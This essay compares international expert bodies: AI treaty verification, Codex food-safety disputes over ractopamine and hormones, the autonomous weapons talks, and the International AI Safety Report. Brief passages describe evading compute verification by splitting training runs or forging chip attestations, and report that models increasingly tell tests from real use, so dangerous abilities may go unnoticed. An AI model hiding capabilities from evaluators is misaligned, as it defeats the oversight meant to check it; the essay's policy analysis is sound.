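AI has no comparable system yet. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on computing power, because developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which are much easier to find than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these methods, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that inspectors inside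 data centres could often substitute for missing technology. The Soviets resisted inspectors in 1958 because they feared spies, and AI companies may object for a similar reason, since they have model weights and trade secrets to protect.

Some of the components run on real hardware. Nvidia's H100 chips have a "confidential computing" mode, which encrypts the work and produces a signed statement of what software the system is running. An open-source tool called AICert uses security hardware to tie a finished model to the code and data that produced it. In late 2025 Nvidia built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the time signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. But engineers designed these protections mainly for customers who do not trust a cloud provider. A government trying to cheat on a treaty would own the building and could take the machines apart. In October 2025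 American university researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. They used the keys to forge the kind of signed statement a verifier would rely on.

Methods for checking what a model was trained on have worked in experiments with small models. The monitoring devices that would sit beside chips in a rival's data centre are mostly still designs, as is any complete system that would combine them.

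No governments appear to have announced a joint trial of such tools. The nearest thing is a series of exercises in 2024 and 2025 in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested how the same models behave and compared results. Such tests would not reveal a hidden training run, and China did not take part.

The test ban's history suggests two problems that a trial could expose early. The first is that the same limit may restrict the two sides unequally. In 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to be about 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold. Later measurements showed that it would have meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. A cap on the computing power used in training could be just as uneven, because a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model from the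 same amount. The second problem is evasion. A developer might spread a training run over many small data centres, each below the size that inspectors watch, much as a state might have hidden a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a cavern. Developers have already trained models across scattered sites, so this is less hypothetical than the cavern method was in 1959.

Governments could start studying either problem without a treaty. They could each declare a few ordinary training runs on an agreed cluster, hide others, and find out how many of the hidden runs the other side's instruments detect.

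## Food safety standards: expert risk assessments with legal weight

Under the test ban treaty, each government judges the data for itself. In food safety, a government that disregards the experts can lose a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and then face tariffs. Few other fields have such penalties for disregarding a scientific assessment.

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists, estimates how much of a substance people can safely eat. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, convene it. The same agencies created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963. Its members are governments, and it uses JECFA's estimates to set standards, such as limits on drug residues in beef.

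Codex standards are voluntary, but since 1995 the WTO has given them legal force in trade disputes. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires governments to base their food rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as a source of them. If a national rule conforms to the Codex standard, the WTO presumes that it is lawful. A government may set a stricter rule, but it then needs a risk assessment to justify the difference, and it may have to defend its science before trade judges. When the evidence is insufficient, it may adopt a provisional rule, provided that it looks for better evidence.

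### Calculating a safe dose

Toxicologists usually start with the highest dose that has no effect on test animals and divide it by a safety factor of 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that someone could eat every day for life without appreciable risk.

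Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. It acts somewhat like adrenaline, so the main concern is its effect on the heart. In rhesus monkeys, heart rate rose at 500 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day but not at 125. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Ractopamine* (2019) sets the US limit on daily intake at 1.25 µg per kilogram, one hundredth of the lower dose.

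JECFA also had evidence from people, and in 2004 it used that instead. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)* describes a study in which six healthy men took single doses, two days apart, that rose from 67 to 597 µg per kilogram. The lowest dose had no effect on their hearts. The committee divided it by ten for differences between people, and by another five to protect sensitive people and allow for the small group. This gave 1.34 µg per kilogram, which it rounded to 1.

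| Evidence | Dose without effect (µg/kg) | Safety factor | Safe intake (µg/kg a day) | For a 60 kg person (µg a day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six men (JECFA's choice) | 67 | 50 | 1 | 60 |
| Monkeys | 125 | 100 | 1.25 | 75 |
| Dogs | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

Codex later set ractopamine limits of 10 µg per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). JECFA assumes a heavy meat diet of 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney a day. That much meat at the Codex limits would contain about 12 µg of ractopamine, well below 60 µg. Some of the gap allows for breakdown products, which make up most of the residue in liver and kidney.

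Under the dog figure, these limits would have been too high, because the same diet would contain about ten times the safe amount. JECFA judged, with support from tests on people, that monkeys' hearts predict the human response better than dogs' hearts do. That judgement was reasonable, but the limits depended on it.

### Hormones, 1995

Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, but its rules also allow a majority vote. The best-known early vote was on growth hormones for cattle. JECFA had found five of them safe if farmers used them properly. The European Community had banned them in the 1980s, and American and Canadian exporters wanted a standard they could use against the ban. Codex members had voted down the hormone limits in 1991, but reconsidered them in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement came into force.

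Spain, speaking for the European Union, proposed postponing the decision until after a scientific conference the Europeans were organising for later that year. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session records that 28 countries supported the delay, including almost all EU members, Norway, Switzerland, Russia and India. The 31 against included the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Japan and China. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

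The two sides disagreed partly over whether Codex should consider anything besides health. At the same session, members adopted four principles on the role of science, over the EU's opposition. One of them lets a government that accepts the health finding but objects on other grounds decline a standard without blocking it. That would have been easy before 1995, but once declining a standard could lead to a WTO case, a government had good reason to stop Codex from adopting it at all.

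The Europeans succeeded in postponing a standard for a second drug on the agenda, a hormone called rBST that makes cows give more milk, by a vote of 33 to 31. Twenty years later Codex still had no standard for rBST, despite a third JECFA assessment, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

### What the EU did after losing

The EU kept its ban. British ministers pointed out that Codex limits did not bind anyone, and in March 1996 EU ministers re-enacted the ban, with only Britain against, according to Hansard (1996). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO.

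They won in January 1998, but on narrower grounds than they had wanted. According to the WTO's summary of the case, *EC – Hormones*, the appeal judges ruled that measures "based on" Codex standards did not have to "conform to" them. The ban failed because it had no rational relationship to a risk assessment. The EU's studies mostly dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general, not with residues in meat. The judges also accepted that a government could rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists.

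The EU could therefore keep its ban if it found evidence to support it. According to the European Commission (2000), the EU ordered a new assessment of six hormones, and its scientific committee concluded in April 1999 that all six might pose a risk. The United States and Canada were not persuaded and imposed retaliatory tariffs, which DTN (2025) puts at just under $117 million and $11.3 million respectively. In 2003 the EU made its ban on oestradiol permanent and its ban on the other five hormones provisional.

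A second WTO case ended inconclusively in 2008. The appeal judges reversed most of the first panel's conclusions, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008). One reason was that two of the scientists advising the panel had worked on JECFA's assessments of the hormones and so were not impartial. The judges still let the sanctions continue.

Under a 2009 settlement, the EU kept the ban but gave duty-free access to 20,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef a year, rising to 45,000, and the United States phased out its sanctions. In August 2025, as the two sides were completing a wider trade deal, the European Commission still called its food safety rules a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025).

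The 1995 standard has not led the EU to lift its ban on hormone-treated beef, but to keep the ban the EU had to pay for a risk assessment, bear sanctions for about a decade and open its market to other American beef. A poorer country would probably have given in. The expert finding also meant that the EU could no longer defend the ban simply by saying that consumers wanted it.

### Ractopamine, 2012

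The Codex committee on drug residues sent the ractopamine limits to the full Commission in 2008, but members could not agree on them for four years. In 2011 they voted 68 to 59 against holding a vote on adoption (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*). In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. Members voted 68 to 64 to go ahead, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions.

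Ballots were secret, but the main opponents were open about their reasons. The EU cited a 2009 conclusion by its own assessor, the European Food Safety Authority, that the study of human hearts could not support a safe daily intake. China was worried about residues in pig organs, which people there often eat. The American delegation's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (USDA, 2012) attributes the opposition mainly to consumer concerns and treats the science as settled, except for a limit on lung tissue.

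This was too dismissive of EFSA's and China's objections. But the EU banned this whole class of drugs as growth promoters in 1996, long before EFSA examined ractopamine, so the scientific doubts cannot have been its original reason for the ban.

The EU kept that ban too, and no country appears to have challenged it at the WTO. EU ministers complained that such a slim majority had damaged Codex's credibility, according to The Pig Site's *Europe Slams Codex over Ractopamine Decision* (2012). The standard had more effect in Taiwan, which the United States had been pressing to accept beef containing ractopamine. Six weeks after the vote, Taiwan's government announced plans to allow residues in beef imports. It adopted the Codex limit for muscle, although it had already been moving towards setting one.

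The narrow margin probably makes no legal difference. In a 2002 case about sardine labelling, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standard counts even if members did not adopt it by consensus. Alemanno and Capodieci see good reasons to extend that ruling to food safety. A standard that passes by two votes would then have the same legal force as one that every member supported, so both sides have reason to contest every vote.

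Governments have also begun to contest standards earlier in the process. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, another growth promoter, arguing that the work would be wasted because they would block any standard. The United States replied that Codex should not prejudge a drug before scientists had assessed it, and the FAO's lawyer largely agreed. JECFA assessed zilpaterol, and in 2023 members adopted limits by 88 votes to 49. China called the vote a failure of Codex, and the EU said it would still refuse meat from treated animals (Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023)). If the EU had succeeded in 2012, it would have controlled the agenda by preventing JECFA from producing a finding for members to debate.

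Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, blames the WTO link for turning a group of food officials who worked by consensus into a body that increasingly decides by majority. The link clearly raised the stakes, although members had already split in a 1991 vote, before it existed. Contested votes are still rare. The session that divided over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits.

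### Are the scientists making policy?

Codex policy is to keep these disputes away from the scientists. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) make JECFA and similar bodies responsible for risk assessment and the Commission responsible for risk management. The two should be functionally separate, to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. Scientists must report their assumptions, uncertainties and minority opinions, and governments decide how to handle the uncertainty.

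If the scientists who assessed ractopamine had also voted on it, governments would have suspected them of favouring one side's farmers. Keeping the two roles separate also lets a government reject a standard without claiming that the science is wrong.

Critics object that scientists cannot complete an assessment without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general form of this argument in 1953. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong.

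The ractopamine assessment contains several choices of this kind. The study of six men produced three no-effect doses, depending on what the researchers measured: 67 µg for the timing and speed of the heart's contractions, 133 µg for heart rate and 200 µg for the amount of blood pumped. JECFA used the lowest, and using the highest would have tripled the safe intake. JECFA and EFSA agreed that six men was a small sample, but JECFA responded by dividing by an extra factor of five, while EFSA refused to set a safe intake at all. They disagreed about how to act on weak evidence, which biology can't settle and Codex's own rules leave to governments.

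The FAO's *General principles of food safety risk management* acknowledge that assessors may need to make "value judgements and policy choices", and recommend that risk managers work with them to set guidelines for these beforehand. This works for routine choices such as the factor of 100. It works less well for unexpected evidence such as a heart study of six volunteers, because nobody would have written a rule for that in advance. It also requires governments to agree on how cautious to be, and the EU and the United States have disagreed about that since the 1980s.

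Incomplete separation is still useful. Because JECFA published its calculation step by step, EFSA could identify the step it rejected, and governments could see that the dispute was about the human study rather than whether ractopamine affects the heart.

### Standards without a dose

AI standards could acquire similar legal force without a new treaty. Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, already requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product rules. If standards for AI products mattered in trade disputes, governments and companies would have more reason to read the experts' work and to fight over who sits on the committees.

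Like AI assessors, JECFA depends on companies for much of its evidence. Elanco, ractopamine's manufacturer, submitted the heart study, which was unpublished. But JECFA at least knew what to ask Elanco for, because toxicologists agree on how to measure a dose and what counts as an effect.

AI researchers have no agreed equivalent, because computing power is an uneven guide to what a model can do. They can score a model on hacking or biology tasks, but they have no accepted way to estimate the resulting harm from a score, so they cannot find a level that has no effect and divide it by a safety factor. Proposed thresholds for AI capabilities rest largely on experts' judgement of which abilities would be dangerous. A trade panel reviewing a ban based on one of these thresholds would have no standard calculation to check and would have to decide which experts to believe.

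## Autonomous weapons talks: diplomats as governmental experts

Codex tries to keep the scientists who estimate a risk apart from the governments that decide what to do about it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the same people do both. The main body is called the Group of Governmental Experts, but most of its members are diplomats and military lawyers who speak for their governments. No independent panel advises them, and they can't turn to the UN Panel because the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI.

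### The convention and its expert group

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules, each for one kind of weapon. Autonomous weapons came before the UN in 2013, when its investigator of unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, warned about them, according to *What are LAWS?*, a background page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Governments held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the formal group, which any party to the convention can join.

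In 2023 the parties gave the group until 2026 to reach diplomatic consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The mandate also mentioned bringing in legal, military and technological expertise, but created no panel to supply it.

Delegations therefore bring their own specialists and write their own technical papers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a US paper on what autonomy means, one from eleven European states on the "human element", and one from Brazil on ethics in robotics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, submits papers and speaks in debates. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, publishes studies and briefs delegates.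 Campaigners can attend formal sessions, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, has presented its case to delegates during the lunch break.

These outsiders have no vote or veto, and states can limit their access. In August 2026 Russia accepted their presence at the group's last session on condition that none of them politicised the work or accused any state, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also consulted the parties and the observers separately, so the ICRC and the campaigners did not always hear states respond to one another.

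### From principles to a draft

The group's first important text was a list of eleven guiding principles, agreed in 2019. Ten dated from the year before, and the one added in 2019 concerns human-machine interaction. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The list doesn't define an autonomous weapon or specify how much control a person must have over one.

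In den Bosch began to fill these gaps in 2024 with a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. By December 2025 it was fairly specific. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have had states limit the kinds of target a system could attack, how long and over what area it could operate, and how many attacks it could make on its own. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for ways to deactivate a weapon in time. But each clause was provisional until states had agreed on everything.

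In a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025), the states that supported the draft wrote that it had benefited from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations. Forty-two states supported it in September 2025, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 a year later.

### Defining the weapon

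Many modern weapons perform some functions autonomously, which makes "autonomous weapons" hard to define. Conn (2025) lists navigation, obstacle detection, target identification and help with decisions among the functions that machines already perform. A definition covering all of these would include a large part of every modern arsenal.

The group's answer was to look only at certain functions. In March 2016 the ICRC brought together representatives of 20 states and 14 individual specialists in robotics, law, policy and ethics to discuss autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, by which it meant selecting and attacking targets. Under this approach, what matters is whether the machine or a person chooses what to hit, not how sophisticated the machine is. The group's definition takes the same approach, so this is probably the clearest case of outside expertise reaching the text. The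 ICRC doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the US Defense Department had used a similar test in its rules since 2012.

In its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group argued over which weapons to count as autonomous. Some states wanted to leave out "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a tank a soldier has picked out, so the draft excluded systems whose users had themselves determined a specific target or a "group of targets". The chair proposed tightening the second phrase to "specific group of targets", while the ICRC wanted "group of specific targets". A "specific group" could mean any tank in a certain valley, with the machine identifying which vehicles are tanks, whereas a group of "specific targets" would mean six particular tanks chosen by the user.

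Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred the ICRC's version, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Spain wanted to keep the chair's word order, and South Korea thought the extra word was redundant next to "targets". Ireland added that a user's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels, a technical problem that Brazil had tried to address.

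The chair's wording stayed, but on the final day he read an interpretation of it into the record, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, the phrase refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the machine only a class of targets and it chooses among them, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This gave the ICRC most of the meaning it wanted, though not the wording. A government that prefers the looser reading can still point out that the chair's explanation isn't in the definition.

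Other changes had less to do with expert advice. The December 2025 draft had described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. Some delegations disliked the phrase, so the final version says "operating together" instead. The chair said the meaning was the same, but the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was clearly not part of the weapon. The new wording is looser, and in a network where sensors and computers swap roles from one attack to the next, it may be impossible to determine in advance what the weapon consists of. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

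South Korea also wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force. Panama objected that the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death, and also protect their property. The final definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained that a separate clause covers any system with that ability, even when its users use it in some other way.

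The group also rejected proposals to define these weapons by what their makers designed them to do. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers uses such a test, and the ICRC had laid the groundwork for that ban through meetings of medical, technical and military specialists. The test works for lasers because a laser built to blind people has few other uses, but it works badly for AI because a software update could turn a drone that needs approval into one that doesn't. The diplomats made the right decision without an independent panel, but they had no technical body to check which existing weapons each version of the definition would cover.

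### The last fifteen hours

Before the session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the parts of the draft that states must not weaken. These included the measures for human judgement and control, and a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable. A system is reliable if it seldom fails, and predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do, including in places where nobody has tested it. UNIDIR's 2020 study of predictability in military AI had given delegates a technical account of why it mattered.

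American and Russian diplomats had both words deleted, according to a Washington Post report based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) dates the changes to the final 15 hours. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua summary of the same report, adds that the diplomats removed a reference to ethics and a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. By then the UN had switched its cameras off and the campaigners had left the room. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

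Austria later complained publicly that "a few delegations" had "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, without naming them. The chair, by contrast, called the report a "monumental result" and said that every delegation had made difficult concessions, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

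The deletions don't seem to reflect a technical disagreement. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration issued in 2023, contained provisions similar to several that American diplomats helped remove. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. American negotiators probably did not want to commit to internationally agreed wording while their own rules were under revision.

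The ICRC also failed to get two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggled to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other, a version of which had appeared in earlier drafts, would have restricted autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but a machine might strike after the troops have got off. The ICRC still wants the ban, and its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, argues for reconsidering it.

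### The Review Conference

The group's report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

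Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a treaty mandate early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegations had put brackets, which mark disputed text, around all its operative parts. Løvold describes how supporters then made concessions through Friday night. A "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2am the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 states had dropped both phrases and agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

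The group will therefore meet for another two years, and the parties will decide on the text's legal status once it is finished. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, as Jurist reports. No technical finding was at issue that night. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and better evidence about target recognition would hardly have changed that.

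### Votes in New York and a commission from The Hague

Most states have been able to state their position at the General Assembly, where one objection can't stop a resolution. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), shows which governments hold which opinions but doesn't assess whether their claims are right. A second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 countries voted for the latest resolution on 29 October 2026.

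These votes aren't binding, but they show that indecision among most governments isn't the cause of the deadlock in Geneva. Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly or negotiate a treaty on their own. Either route would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is the closest thing to an independent expert body in this field. The Dutch government launched it in 2023, and its members served as individuals. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, mainly advises armed forces and developers to build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the start, instead of checking a finished product. The commission covered much more than weapons, and no government could delete any of its report. The parties to the convention had to decide what to do with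 their own group's report, but they could ignore the commission's. So far it has probably mainly influenced officials and officers who already wanted such rules.

### Should governments be the experts?

The first argument for the present format is secrecy. Armed forces know how their systems perform in combat and won't give the details to a panel of academics. Turkey, a major exporter of drones, stated for the record that nothing in the group's report required it to share source code or training data. The second argument is that governments have to apply whatever they agree. A definition is more likely to end up in a targeting manual if military lawyers have spent three years arguing over it than if outsiders wrote it. Britain praised the group's report partly for these reasons and wanted future work to keep drawing on legal, military and technical expertise.

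Critics answer that every delegation can bring its own facts. Russia told the other parties in September that autonomous weapons had big advantages for protecting people in war and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The ICRC thinks that using them against people would nearly always carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Both positions rest partly on testable claims about how the machines perform, but the group has no way to test them or to say which is better supported. Relying on delegations for facts also favours rich states, because a small delegation that can't examine an autonomous weapon has to take another government's word, or the ICRC's.

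The group establishes facts and drafts text. Governments have to do the drafting themselves, through their diplomats, but others can help establish the facts. Governments also chose the members of the Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing, but those members were seismologists with a narrow technical mandate.

The parties could set up a similar body alongside the group in 2027. Its first question could be how long after launch a user can still predict which objects a system will attack, which was Ireland's concern about the definition. Armies could test this with unarmed drones on a shared range and publish the error rates without revealing any code. Creating the body would also need consensus, so Russia and the United States would each have to agree.

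## The International AI Safety Report: an assessment without government approval

Independent scientists write the International AI Safety Report. Governments can comment on drafts but cannot delete a sentence, whereas in the autonomous weapons talks they act as both experts and authors. About thirty governments asked for the report at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio credits the IPCC as the inspiration, although the Safety Report, unlike the IPCC, has neither elected officers nor line-by-line approval.

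### Three editions and two updates

The organisers timed each main edition for an AI summit.

| Edition | Summit | Contributors | Countries nominating advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 75 experts | 30 |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Paris | 96 experts | 30 |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | None | 18 and 13 writers | 30 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | New Delhi | Over 100 experts | 29 |

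The UN and the European Union have nominated advisers throughout, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined them for the first full edition.

Britain does much of the administration. Its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the Crown owns the copyright. Bengio thanked the British government for its operational support. The front matter of the editions includes no budget, so it is unclear what the work costs or whether anyone else helps pay for it.

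The writers have had trouble keeping up with their subject. They finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. In a chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) explained that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach. He warned that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. An IPCC chair could not add a new finding to an approved summary in this way.

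That autumn the team began to publish short updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered capabilities and explained that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. Models released in early 2024 had scored less than 5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 subjects. By August 2025 the best models scored about 26%.

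### The chair has the last word

The UK government's short document *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out the rules for the assessment. The chair appoints the writers and the senior advisers, and has final authority over the scope and content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that attended the Bletchley summit could nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Writers may not recommend policies. They may use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be high quality.

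Governments interpreted "expert" in different ways. For the first full edition, Brazil, Chile and Germany chose academics or researchers, while France, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates chose people from their own administrations. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. A comment from the panel may therefore be a scientist's opinion, a ministry's position or something in between, and the writers can decide how much weight to give it.

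If panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for agreement. If they can't find it, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. An objecting government can therefore only add a note to the text, whereas a few governments could remove figures from the IPCC's summary in Berlin in 2014.

Only Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe, has an entry in the interim edition's list of differing views. Seoighe objected to the report's negative tone and wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such appendix. Perhaps everyone was satisfied, or perhaps members put their objections in footnotes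 or kept them private. A printed dissent changes nothing and has no consequences for the chair, so a government with a serious objection has little reason to write one.

The report gives more space to disagreement among scientists. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. This summary is fair to all of them but not very informative, because a delegate can't tell whether "some" means three people or three hundred. The IPCC's fixed scales are more precise. The 2026 edition moves partway towards that precision by including forecasts from a specialist institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

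The 2024 rules applied only to the first report, and the secretariat was supposed to review them before any later report. The UK government publishes the rules on its page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which shows only one change up to July 2025, a new list of panel members. The 2026 team describes much the same process, so it probably worked under the 2024 rules.

### The evidence dilemma

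AI can improve sharply within months, but researchers need much longer to establish what harm it does. The 2025 edition calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that ineffective rules can become entrenched. The UN Panel has since described a similar problem, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

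Suppose a government is deciding whether to make developers prove, before they release a model, that it can't help someone make a biological weapon. If models give no real help, the rule wastes money and delays useful products. If they do give real help and the government has waited, someone who wants such a weapon may already have the model. The second mistake is harder to correct, because a parliament can repeal a bad rule, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has put its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) online for anyone to download.

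How to weigh the two mistakes is a question of risk management, which the International AI Safety Report mostly leaves to governments. The interim edition came closest to answering it. Its conclusion nearly made a recommendation by citing the precautionary principle as a reason to seek consensus urgently and put resources into addressing the risks.

The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Under some schemes, new evidence of danger automatically triggers particular safety measures. Under others, developers must supply evidence of safety before they release a model. When the evidence is poor, the release goes ahead under the first approach but waits under the second. Triggers also depend on reliable tests, and the 2026 edition reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

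The ozone negotiators faced a similar dilemma in 1987. They agreed to a partial cut with scheduled reviews, so they could correct it if it proved too large or too small. That was easier for a few chemicals than it would be for a technology whose uses keep changing, but an AI agreement could use the same method.

### Biological weapons, edition by edition

The findings on biological weapons are a good test of whether the report follows the evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) said in May 2024 that general-purpose AI systems did "not present a clear current threat" in biology. Few researchers had tested whether a model gives a would-be attacker more help than the internet does, and their results were mixed. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, citing a lack of research.

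The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 used stronger wording. Recent systems could give some instructions and troubleshooting advice for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. In new experiments, a model sometimes produced better plans for making a biological weapon than human experts with internet access. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The report added that real attempts would still take considerable resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research was classified.

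The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having released new models with extra safeguards. The companies' internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. The 2026 edition repeats the point without naming the developers and specifies that the concern is help for novices. It also acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back.

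The International AI Safety Report changed in response to new evidence, but it also began applying a different standard. The 2024 text considered whether anyone had shown that the models were dangerous, while by 2026 the report was saying that developers couldn't show that they were safe. Both could be true of the same model, so part of the apparent rise in risk comes from the stricter standard, which the companies adopted first. The later findings also rely heavily on companies' tests of their own products, which outsiders can seldom repeat.

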